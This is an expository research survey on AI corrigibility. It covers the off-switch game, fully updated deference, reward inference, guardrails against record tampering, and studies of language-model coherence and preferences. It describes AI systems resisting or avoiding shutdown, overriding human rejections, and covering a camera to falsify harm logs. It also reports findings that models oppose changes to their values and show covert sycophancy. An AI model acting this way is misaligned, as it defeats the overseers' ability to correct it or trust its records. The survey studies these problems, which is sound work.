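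### The off-switch game

Russell and his colleagues formalized this idea in 2016 as *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a human and a robot share a reward function that only the human knows. Researchers now usually call such problems *assistance games*. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), these games remove incentives for deception because the robot's success depends on what the human wants, not on the feedback the human gives.

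*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small assistance game to work out when a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot is considering an action worth $U$ to the human. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the robot thinks that $U$ is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. Acting at once is then worth 0 on average. A human who knows $U$ will let the robot go ahead only when $U$ is positive, which happens half the time, and in those cases $U$ averages 0.5. Waiting is therefore worth

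$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.5 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 0 = 0.25$$

The robot waits, although nobody gave it a rule about obedience. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to both positive and negative values of $U$. Its advantage is

$$\Delta = \min\{\,P(U>0)\,E[U \mid U>0],\;\; P(U<0)\,E[-U \mid U<0]\,\}$$

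A robot that is certain of $U$ gains nothing by waiting for the human's decision, and loses if that decision might be wrong. A robot that regards being switched off as a random event, like a lightning strike, also has no reason to wait.

A robot should not always defer to a human. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. Designers also can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would have no basis for choosing which action to propose. In their simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

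### When every value in the prior is positive

Suppose the robot's prior allows only two values of $U$, +0.2 and +0.6, and makes them equally likely. Acting has an expected value of 0.4. Asking the human first has the same expected value, because the robot expects the human to approve in both cases. If asking reduces the payoff by even 0.01, the robot acts without asking, even if the true value of $U$ is −0.5.

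The formula for $\Delta$ explains why. When acting looks good on average, the advantage of waiting equals the loss that the robot expects to avoid by asking, and the robot calculates this loss from its own prior. If the prior leaves out the harm, the robot has no reason to ask about it.

The same thing can happen at the bridge. Suppose the robot is unsure whether a collapse counts as −1, −10 or −20. After a pass from the sensor, crossing is worth +0.91, +0.50 or +0.04. All three values are positive, so the robot has no reason to ask which figure is right. If it also gave a 1% probability to the correct figure of −100, asking would raise its expected value by about 0.036, and it would ask whenever the penalty for asking was smaller than that. Uncertainty can therefore correct a wrong best guess, but only if the prior includes a figure close enough to the correct one.

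A robot that waits for a human's decision can still dismiss a rejection as a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model an imperfect human who approves an action of value $U$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-U/\beta})$, where a larger $\beta$ means more mistakes. Suppose the robot believes an action is equally likely to be worth +0.2 or +0.6, so its estimate of $U$ is 0.4. With $\beta = 0.2$, the human would reject the action about 27% of the time if it were worth +0.2 and about 5% of the time if it were worth +0.6. One rejection therefore lowers the robot's estimate to 0.26. Further rejections bring the estimate closer to 0.2 but never below it, so the robot still expects the action to be beneficial and will override the human if it can.

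The robot could at least notice that something is wrong. If the true value is −0.5, this human rejects the action 92% of the time, far more often than either hypothesis predicts. In 2017, Milli and colleagues proposed a robot that obeys for a fixed number of steps and checks how well its model predicts the human's orders. This catches errors that show up during those steps, but not errors about situations that arise only later.

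### When the human might answer wrongly

Russell illustrates the game with Alice and her AI assistant, Rob, who may book her an expensive hotel. If Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, the expected value of booking is 10 and that of asking first is 18. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) changes the range to between −10 and 90. The expected values are then 40 for booking and 40.5 for asking, so Rob still asks, but the advantage of asking has fallen from 8 to 0.5.

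Neth then supposes that Alice's answer is misleading with probability $\varepsilon$, for example because Rob mishears her or because she is lying or deceiving herself. Asking is worth $40.5 - 41\varepsilon$, so Rob books without asking if $\varepsilon$ is above about 1.2%. At 2%, he would want to book even if she said no, because there would still be a 16% chance that she wants the hotel. She would gain 45 on average if she does and lose 5 if she doesn't, so booking would be worth about +2.8.

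Rob still values information, and he would be happy to hear Alice's answer if he were free to ignore it. The theorem covers deferring, which means doing what Alice says, and Neth shows that an agent can have a reason to listen without having a reason to defer.

Rob's behavior is sensible if his prior is sensible. If he thought that a bad hotel would cost Alice 100 on average instead of 5, he would ask unless the chance of a misleading answer was above about 20%. So a robot that recognizes how much harm it could do will ask even quite unreliable humans. But designers turned to uncertainty because they found it hard to write down the right reward function, and Neth sees no reason to think that the right prior over reward functions is any easier to write down. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the compatible result that, with an imperfectly rational human, uncertainty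 is necessary for the robot to keep its off switch, but it may not be sufficient.

Neth also questions whether real agents would always want to learn. The theorem that free information never hurts assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain to update by Bayes' rule. Agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes, or that use sets of probabilities, sometimes refuse free information. Infra-Bayesian agents use such sets to handle a misspecified world model, so they may have less incentive to ask about their objective. A designer would have to check whether using the sets weakens the protection that asking gives against a wrong objective.

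### A sign error in the reward function

A mistake in the code can have the same effect as a bad prior. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an AI system that can take a risky action or a safe one worth 1. The risky action is really worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. This makes it worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases a programmer has typed a plus instead of the minus, so the system calculates $2 + 52\theta$.

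The faulty system is properly uncertain about $\theta$ and can learn it from the human. But under its formula the risky action is worth at least 2 whatever $\theta$ is, so no order can change its choice. The fault coincides with $\theta = 1$ in 5% of cases, which lowers the human's average payoff by 2.5. This exceeds everything the human can gain in the other cases, so the human would do better not to use the system.

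Adding a shutdown option worth 0 does not help, because the faulty system prefers the risky action to shutting down. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) derives a more general negative result from a similar mistake, a reward that is positive even in states people consider catastrophic. An agent that can remain in such states will prefer remaining there to a shutdown worth 0, however unsure it is about which of them it is in.

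Carey prefers a system that obeys shutdown orders automatically, whatever it calculates. The human can first order the safe action, then order a shutdown if the system disobeys. This strategy has an expected value of 0.9. Automatic shutdown needs only one small, verified piece of code instead of a correct prior and a correct reward function.

The hard-coded switch works only if the system can't avoid situations where the human can use it, because a faulty system that finds a way to avoid them will do so. Designers might give the system exactly as much reward as a shutdown would take away, an idea known as *utility indifference*. In Carey's simple version, the system then stays where the human can press the button if avoiding the button would leave the system slightly worse off, but not if avoiding it would bring even a trivial gain, such as reusing the button's hardware.

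### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that uncertainty gives an AI system a reason to defer only until it has learned what it needs. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* illustrates the argument with a system that considers three utility functions. The system is pursuing the first when it sees its programmers approach the shutdown button. It concludes that the first is wrong and considers the other two equally likely.

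With invented numbers, its options might look like this:

| Option | Value by the system's own estimate |
|---|---|
| Pursue the second utility function, or the third | 50 |
| Pursue a compromise between them | 55 |
| Shut down and let the humans pursue the right one | 70 |
| Avoid shutdown, find out which is right, then pursue it | 95 |

With only the first three options, the system would let humans shut it down, even though they are less capable than it is. The last option removes the advantage of deferring. It is available whenever humans act on their preferences, because the system can then learn by watching them. Designers could try to make the system believe that it can learn nothing from human behavior, but then it would also learn nothing from seeing a human approach the button.

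Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noticed a version of this problem. In their game, the switch is the robot's only source of information about $U$. They acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

Defenders of assistance games reasonably reply that a system that has learned what people want, and is better than they are at providing it, would be right to stay on, because shutting it down would be a mistake by the humans' own standards. Arbital doesn't dispute this. It says that if designers could write a prior that reliably led to the right values, they would have solved the problem of aligning a superintelligent system. The objection is about priors that lead to the wrong values. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines an AI that plans to fill the universe with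 paperclips in humanity's favorite color and is uncertain only about the color, so it would learn a lot from people but still make paperclips.

So both sides agree that the prior is decisive, but they disagree about what an off switch is for. If it is only a way for the system to learn, it is no longer needed once the system has learned, but if it is there in case the designers chose the wrong prior, the system's confidence after learning is no reason to give it up.

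### What behavior reveals about preferences

A larger prior over objectives isn't enough if human behavior is the only evidence about which objective is right. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behavior alone can't identify a person's reward function. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behavior and includes all of the person's biases. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward function.

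Suppose a driver always takes the detour around a doubtful bridge. At least four explanations fit:

- the driver dislikes collapses and plans well;
- the driver loves collapses and always does the opposite of what would bring them about;
- the driver wants nothing and follows a fixed routine;
- the driver wants precisely to perform these actions, like the twitching robot.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. The evidence is then equally likely under all four explanations, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative probabilities the same as in the prior. An AI system that acts on the wrong explanation could do great damage. Whatever the system does, its loss would be at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the evidence.

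Scientists usually break such ties by preferring the simpler explanation, but that doesn't help here. Reversing both the reward function and the planner takes only a few extra symbols, so the driver who loves collapses is about as simple to describe as the one who dislikes them. The third and fourth explanations may be simpler than the first, since they add almost nothing to a description of the behavior, while a realistic account of someone's wishes and biases contains much more. Simplicity also depends on the programming language, as it does for AIXI. Designers could choose a language that favors the sensible explanation, but they would then be supplying the answer themselves.

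Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers have to add *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people want or how rational they are that no observation of behavior can establish. They don't think this is hopeless, because people constantly judge one another to be irrational and often agree, so they must share many such assumptions. The theorem leaves room for a good prior, but it implies that evidence from behavior cannot make up for a bad one.

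### A nearly correct model of people

Designers could assume that people mostly choose what they prefer, with some random errors. This rules out the driver who always does the opposite, but the assumption is only roughly true. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies how wrong the inferred rewards can be when such an assumption is slightly off. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behavior. The paper measures the error by how differently the inferred and true reward functions rank the possible courses of action.

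If the model has the right form but assumes the wrong amount of random error, the inferred reward still ranks everything correctly. But any mistake about how much people care about the future, however small, can cause a large error.

In an invented example, a learner assumes that people value a reward one step later at 99% of its immediate value, when the true figure is 98%. Any reward function can be modified by adding a bonus of 990 for entering a certain place and a penalty of 1,000 one step later. At 99%, the penalty is worth 990 on arrival, so it cancels the bonus and the addition doesn't affect behavior. The learner therefore can't tell from behavior whether the addition belongs in the reward function. At 98%, the penalty is worth only 980, so the addition makes the place worth 10 more. If the inferred reward function includes the addition and nothing else in it is worth more than about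 1, a system that pursued it at the true rate would mainly try to visit that place.

Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for mistakes about what people's actions lead to. They also show that for every model in which behavior changes smoothly with reward, a tiny change in the observed behavior can correspond to a nearly opposite reward function. This last result is less alarming than it sounds, because the measure of error ignores how strong a preference is. Someone who barely prefers tea to coffee behaves almost exactly like someone who barely prefers coffee to tea, and although their preferences are opposite, neither would much mind getting the wrong drink. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that other measures might allow weaker guarantees.

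These are worst cases, and a learner with a reasonable prior would probably not infer a bonus of 990 for no reason. Skalse and Abate suggest excluding such reward functions from the start, but this requires keeping the true one in. They also suggest combining behavior with other kinds of data, and using methods that allow for some error in the reward. Other researchers have tried to improve the model of people itself, and *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists two approaches: adding detail by hand and learning the model from data. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to the second, so it too needs assumptions that the data can't supply.

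### What newer assistance games assume

Recent work has made assistance games more practical without removing these premises. *AssistanceZero* tests whether deep reinforcement learning can solve these games, and identifies two obstacles. The assistant has to make decisions while uncertain about the reward, which computer scientists consider intractable in the general case, and it needs a model that predicts how people will respond to its actions.

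*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) uses the standard definition, in which both players know the prior over situations and goals. How the robot updates on a human action depends on what the human would have done in other cases, because that determines the action's likelihood. A robot with the wrong model of the human will therefore misread an action even if it observes it perfectly.

*Human Control* (2023) proves that a robot playing such a game will shut down when it should if, among other conditions, it knows what the human has observed and never receives an unnecessary shutdown request. These conditions are useful because engineers can check some of them for a particular system, such as whether the robot and its operator see the same camera images, though others depend on the operator's judgment.

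*The Specification Trap* (2025) questions a more basic assumption, that a person has a utility function at all. In an assistance game, the AI system is uncertain which utility function a person has, but its prior includes only utility functions. If people's values conflict or have gaps, as with the choice between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, none of the functions in the prior is correct, however many there are. The paper adds that an inferred reward may stop applying once the AI system has changed the environment. A utility function is probably a good enough approximation for a robot that only books hotels, but it is harder to defend for a system that makes permanent changes to people's lives.

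### Harm that occurred and harm that was recorded

Designers could teach a system only what counts as harm, instead of everything people want. But direct evidence of harm has a similar gap, because the system learns from records. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories for their 2024 guardrail that differ only in what the harm variable means. In the first, it is 1 when harm has occurred, and in the second, it is 1 when somebody or something has recorded harm.

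As long as the recording works, both theories make the same predictions, so every observation has the same likelihood under both. The likelihood ratio is 1, and

$$\frac{P(\text{occurred} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{recorded} \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{occurred})}{P(\text{recorded})} \times 1$$

If the odds start at 3 to 1 in favor of the first theory, they are still 3 to 1 after a million accurate records.

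The odds between the two theories change only when the recording fails, and then they tend to shift toward the wrong theory. Suppose the robot covers a camera before driving onto a weak bridge, the bridge collapses, and the log shows a safe crossing. If such an entry had a probability of 1% under the first theory and 100% under the second, the odds fall from 3 to 1 to about 1 to 33. After that, the guardrail would mostly treat covering the camera as a way to prevent harm.

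Bengio and colleagues propose preventing the first act of tampering. With a low enough cutoff $\alpha$, both theories very probably stay in the credible set as long as the recording works. If the first theory counts tampering itself as harmful, the most pessimistic estimate of harm in the set will be high for any action that tampers, and the guardrail will block that action. The recording then keeps working, so the same argument applies to the next action. A guardrail that averaged over theories could not rely on this, because a theory with a low posterior has little effect on the average.

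This is a clever use of pessimism because the guardrail doesn't need to identify the true theory. But it does need to identify in advance which actions would interfere with the records, and interference has to count as harm under the true theory. The guardrail also can't stop a storm from breaking the camera, since it checks only the agent's own actions.

### Choosing the harmful event

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues want their 2026 Predictor to use rewritten data that would distinguish most reports of harm from actual harm. But direct measurements count as facts, so a covered camera could still mislead the Predictor.

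People have to choose the harmful event that the safety theorem covers and the limit on how far the system may raise that event's probability. If they choose "somebody dies in a bridge collapse", the guardrail will not block advice to close every doubtful bridge in a city, even though the closures would delay ambulances. If they choose "somebody ends up worse off", it may block an honest report on a weak bridge because the report would hurt the builder.

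The argument that dangerous Predictors are rare works only for harms that require many coordinated errors. It doesn't cover "a truck falls through a bridge", which is a clear and sensible definition of harm, because one wrong answer could cause it. A designer who picks an event to suit the theorem could end up with a strong guarantee about a harm that was never the main worry.

The system also can't settle the choice between definitions of harm by collecting more data about the world. It could give some probability to each of several definitions, as the 2024 guardrail does with different readings of a definition. But people who disagree about whether delayed ambulances count as harm may agree on how long the ambulances took. Evidence about the delay then has a likelihood ratio of 1 between their definitions, so it favors neither. Only evidence about what people want could favor one definition,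 and interpreting that evidence requires the same assumptions about people that make preferences so hard to infer.

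## Whether current AI models are coherent, and whether coherent models behave better

The theorems about guardrails, off switches and misspecified learners describe ideal agents. The AI systems people mostly use are language models, which nobody designed to satisfy the axioms of decision theory. Researchers have tested how close these models come, but have used "coherent" to mean three different properties.

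| Property | A model scores well if | A robot that would score well and still cross weak bridges |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic coherence | Its probabilities fit together and change as Bayes' rule requires | One whose prior is that only 0.1% of bridges are weak |
| Consistency of preferences | Its choices fit a single ranking of outcomes | One that counts a collapse as −1 |
| Low variance of errors | It makes the same mistakes every time | One that always crosses |

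Coherence, as decision theorists define it, doesn't require low variance. An agent that is indifferent between two routes can toss a coin every time without violating any axiom.

### Do models update like Bayesians?

A language model can learn a pattern from examples in its prompt without further training. Several researchers had suggested that this *in-context learning* is approximately Bayesian. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested this in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* by having models continue a series of data.

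Suppose a Bayesian who follows Laplace's rule has seen 30 heads in 50 flips and so gives heads a probability of 31/52. The Bayesian now makes up a flip, using that probability, and updates on it as if it were real. The new probability is 32/53 after a made-up head and 31/53 after a made-up tail. On average it is

$$\frac{31}{52}\times\frac{32}{53}+\frac{21}{52}\times\frac{31}{53}=\frac{31}{52}$$

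which is where it started. Made-up data contain no information, so they shouldn't change a forecast on average. Statisticians call this the *martingale property*, and every Bayesian has it when the order of the data doesn't matter.

Falck and colleagues gave language models 50 simulated coin flips and had them generate 25 or 100 more. Over 25 flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 flips, more models fell outside that range. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed a version that described patients' symptoms in words.

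Small errors could explain the failures over longer runs. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each flip has a 22% chance of going wrong at least once in 25 flips and a 63% chance in 100. These models are several generations old, but the result is a reason to doubt that a model reading its own history updates roughly as a Bayesian would, which Xu and colleagues' experiments on sycophancy assume.

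In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested forecasts of real events against ten rules of probability, such as the rule that the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1. They measured each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts, much as in a Dutch book. They counted a violation if it was at least as bad as giving an event a probability of 50% and its negation 60%.

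OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, broke the negation rule for 58% of the questions taken from prediction markets. Its forecasts changed by a similar amount for 56% of the questions when they were reworded. More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.85 depending on the questions and the measure. Paleka and colleagues note that this is partly because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

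Newer models do much better on simple problems. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates bad decisions caused by wrong beliefs from those caused by not acting on correct beliefs. Suppose a bridge has a 4.6% chance of being weak, so that crossing it loses 3.61 on average. A robot that puts the chance at 0.5% and crosses has a wrong belief, while one that correctly reports 4.6% and crosses anyway fails to act on its belief. Both lose the same amount.

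Researchers showed models a table of past cases, asked for the probability of an outcome in a new case, and separately asked for decisions under nine different sets of penalties. When each case had at most one feature, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no errors that increased their penalties with reasoning switched on. With three or five features, such models began to make these errors, mostly because their beliefs were wrong.

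Some of this loss may have arisen because the models interpreted the data differently. The true probability depended only on how many features were present, and the losses shrank when Sun and colleagues scored the models using a rule based on which features were present. But GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched off also had trouble with the decision itself, choosing the best action only 87% to 90% of the time even when the prompt stated the probability.

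Training can bring a model closer to Bayes' rule. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines models that Linlu Qiu and colleagues trained to recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and is then told which one the user preferred, so it can gradually infer how much the user cares about features such as price and duration. One model was trained on the user's actual choices, and another on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, which are sometimes wrong because the assistant starts with no information about the user.

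The model that learned from the assistant matched its choices 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model that learned from the right answers and about a third for the original model. This comparison favors the first model because it learned from the assistant. Other results suggest that it learned more than surface imitation. Changing the order of the evidence made no significant difference, as Bayes' rule requires. When the model's choice differed from the assistant's, the model gave the assistant's second choice an average probability of 52% and the assistant's last choice 17%. Tsvilodub and colleagues also partly changed the model's recommendations by inserting a different belief about the user into its internal activity.

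A language model can learn to approximate Bayesian updating on a small problem whose exact answer is known, but LawZero's Predictor would have to approximate a posterior that nobody can calculate to check the approximation.

### Do models have consistent preferences?

In research on AI models, a "preference" usually means only a tendency to choose one thing over another, whether or not the model feels anything. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, presenting the pairs in both orders and accepting only "A" or "B" as an answer.

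They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with an average $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ to allow for wavering. The model should choose $x$ over $y$ with probability

$$P(x \succ y)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal averages give 50%, and a gap as large as the combined spread gives 84%. If the fitted utilities correctly predict choices left out of the fitting, the preferences are close to a single ranking.

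The predictions improved as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a circle like the one with the apple, the pear and the quince, compared with the 25% that random choices would produce. Larger models also valued gambles closer to their expected utility. The largest models picked their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time when they answered open questions in their own words.

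Mazeika and colleagues found some of these consistent values shocking. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also more opposed to having their values changed in future, but they were generally more averse to gaining power by coercion.

The exchange rates between lives are less reliable than they seem. Mazeika and colleagues calculated them from curves of the form $U(N)=a\ln N+b$, where $N$ is the number of lives. If two countries have the same $a$ and their values of $b$ differ by $\Delta b$, the exchange rate is $e^{\Delta b/a}$. With $\Delta b = 0.23$, the rate is 1.26 when $a$ is 1 but 10 when $a$ is 0.1. A model whose preferences depend little on the number of lives can therefore have an extreme exchange rate even if it only slightly favors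 one country.

Forced choices can also hide the lack of a clear preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that they had no preference or that it depends, and the models gave one of these answers to between 48% and 100% of questions about their stated preferences. A model forced to choose can show indifference by splitting its answers evenly, but it can't show that its answer would depend on the details.

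In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue that a ranking of fixed outcomes is too easy a test. They took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. Then they compared every version with the same 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one.

On average, the 16 model configurations passed this test in only 59.5% of cases, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, passed in 80.1%. Larger models didn't reliably do better. Without reasoning, the smallest GPT-5.4 model scored 25.3%, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Reasoning raised all three scores by 17 to 33 percentage points. When the models compared two versions directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time, so the failures don't come from an inability to tell which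 version is better.

The test is very strict, because one fewer choice out of 20 at any step counts as a failure. Ajayi and colleagues also report that the choices mostly moved in the right direction, and that a curve that never falls fits them well. Their results are therefore compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues. Models have rough rankings that become unreliable in the details. Those details can matter when a model answers in numbers. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models to estimate people's preferences about flights, apartments and hotels numerically, such as how much someone would pay. No single utility function came close to reproducing the answers.

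A consistent ranking of outcomes may also have little influence on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, confirmed that seven models had consistent rankings, which predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for an outcome the model ranked highly only 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance.

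The models could have done better work, because urging them to try harder produced the better version 76.8% of the time. Their work also got worse when the money would go to a harmful cause, so they did not ignore the sponsor. But writing quality is only one kind of behavior, and a preference that doesn't affect effort could still affect which option an agent picks.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, studied choices of this second kind by having 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they chose. More capable models had fewer circular preferences. When the tasks were questions from Quora, the correlation between capability and circular preferences was −0.67, and it weakened to −0.60 after they removed models that strongly favored either the first or the second option. For professional tasks, removing such models left no clear trend. Some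 apparent gains in coherence may therefore come from a weaker tendency to choose by position.

### Do models make the same mistakes every time?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They divide a model's error into two parts:

$$\text{Error}=\text{Bias}^2+\text{Variance}$$

Suppose a bridge can carry 40 tons and two models estimate its limit many times. One always answers 50, and the other answers 30 half the time and 50 otherwise. Both have an average squared error of 100. The first model's error is all bias, but the second's answers average 40, the correct limit, so its error is all variance. Hägele and colleagues call variance divided by total error *error-incoherence*, which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

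Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family in the summer of 2025, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. On science questions, coding tasks and multiple-choice safety questions, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Among attempts at the same question, variance also made up a larger share of the error in longer attempts, though accuracy was similar, so differences in question difficulty don't fully explain the pattern. This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes erratic answers, because a confused model may both reason for longer and guess.

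Model size had mixed effects on error-incoherence. Larger Qwen3 models had less of it on easy questions and tended to have more on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the minimum of a function. As these models grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn which point to aim for before they learned to reach it reliably.

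*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the "Hot Mess" paper switches between this technical definition and the ordinary meaning of "incoherence". The objection is fair, because the metric measures the share of error that comes from variance, not the total amount of error. A model can therefore become safer while its error-incoherence rises. For example, if its squared bias falls from 50 to 1 and its variance falls from 50 to 9, its total error falls by 90% but its error-incoherence rises from 50% to 90%.

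Measuring bias also requires knowing the right answer. A model that consistently pursued a hidden goal would appear biased on a test that covered the relevant behavior, but multiple-choice questions and coding tests may not cover it. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they can say little with confidence about open-ended goals or hidden objectives.

Agents can fail in both ways. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) used repeated runs of the same tasks to tell them apart. Agents consistently took a wrong path on tasks they always failed, but drifted at random from a successful path on tasks they sometimes completed.

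### Does making a model more coherent improve its behavior?

None of these models is coherent enough for a theorem about ideal agents to apply to it directly. Developers might try to train models to be more coherent, but comparing existing models doesn't tell us whether this would improve their behavior, because the more coherent models are often more capable in other ways too. Experiments that change one model's coherence are more informative.

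Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asked GPT-4o mini several related questions and adjusted the answers to remove contradictions. The forecaster became more consistent on the rules they corrected for, but not reliably on other rules, and its accuracy didn't reliably improve. They point out that a forecaster could pass three of the ten checks by answering 50% to everything.

Better beliefs don't guarantee better decisions. When Sun and colleagues rewarded models only for accurate probabilities, the probabilities improved but the decisions didn't necessarily improve with them. Rewarding only good decisions improved the decisions but not the stated probabilities. Rewarding both could improve both, but the gains depended on asking for answers in the same format during training and testing.

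Variance is easier to reduce than bias. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each science question, which cut the variance in proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged. If a model starts with a variance of 100 and a squared bias of 4, averaging 32 answers lowers the variance to about 3, so squared bias makes up more than half of the remaining error. An agent often can't use this method, because many actions can't be repeated and averaged.

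Ajayi and colleagues make a good case for coherence on other grounds. If a model's values don't fit together, we can infer little from its good behavior in one situation about what it will do in the next. Coherence would make tests more informative, but it would also make a model act more reliably on its values, whether they are good or bad.

For example, Wang and colleagues found that all 20 models preferred to avoid questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. All else equal, this aversion would lower the chance of choosing such a question from 50% to about 14%. Wang and colleagues call it covert sycophancy, because the model avoids the uncomfortable subject instead of flattering the user. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because models also labeled the questions, and they disagreed moderately about the labels. The aversion would matter little in an ordinary chat, where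 the user picks the question, but more for an agent that decides which problems to bring to its user's attention.

To change such a preference, developers have to change the model's values, not make them more consistent. Mazeika and colleagues tried this by training a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. The training reduced the model's political bias, including in situations outside the training data, but someone still had to decide that the assembly was the right standard.

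Hägele and colleagues make a similar point about training objectives. They divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what the developers intended. More capable models may eventually have little variance and follow their training objective closely, in which case most of the remaining error would come from the developers' mistakes in setting that objective. In their summary of the paper, they therefore warn that coherent pursuit of badly chosen goals remains a problem, and recommend more research on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its developers wanted.

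## What verified software shows about where errors remain

Nobody has yet deployed an AI system under a guarantee like Bengio's, so there is no record of how such guarantees fail in use. The closest substitute is the record of *formal verification*, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program meets its specification and a computer checks the proof. These proofs also rest on premises, and people have spent decades looking for errors in the verified programs.

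### A sorting routine that returns nothing

Suppose engineers want a routine that sorts a list of numbers, and they specify only that the output must be in order. If the output is $y_1, \dots, y_n$, they have to prove that

$$y_i \le y_{i+1} \quad \text{for every } i \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } n-1$$

A routine that always returns an empty list satisfies this. An empty list has no neighboring numbers to compare, so no pair is out of order, and the proof is valid. The engineers can add requirements, but some of the obvious ones still let wrong outputs through:

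| Proved property of the output | Wrong output that still passes, for the input 3, 1, 3 |
|---|---|
| It is in order | An empty list |
| It is in order and as long as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| It is in order, as long as the input, and includes every value in the input | 1, 1, 3 |
| It is in order and includes every value exactly as often as the input does | None |

A specification can also be too strict. If the engineers require each number to be larger than the one before, no routine can meet the requirement without dropping one of the threes, so their proof will fail and they will notice. They get no such warning when a specification is too weak, because the weakness doesn't make the proof fail.

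The proof also depends on assumptions. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) gives the example of binary search, which finds an item by repeatedly halving a list and works only if the list is already sorted. The proof applies to the routine as the engineers wrote it. The compiler that translates the routine into machine instructions, the runtime that manages its memory, and the processor that executes it all belong to the trusted base, along with the program that checks the proof.

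### Early critics and early tests

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), by Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis, argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because other mathematicians read its proof, teach it and use it, and that nobody would do this for the long, dull proof of a program. It also argued that because people's requirements are informal, the step from a requirement to a formal specification must be informal too. Proof checkers have largely answered the complaint about dull proofs, since nobody has to read a proof that a machine has checked, but they have not made the step from requirement to specification any more formal.

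James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that a proof can establish facts about an algorithm but not about a physical computer, whose behavior we know only from experience.

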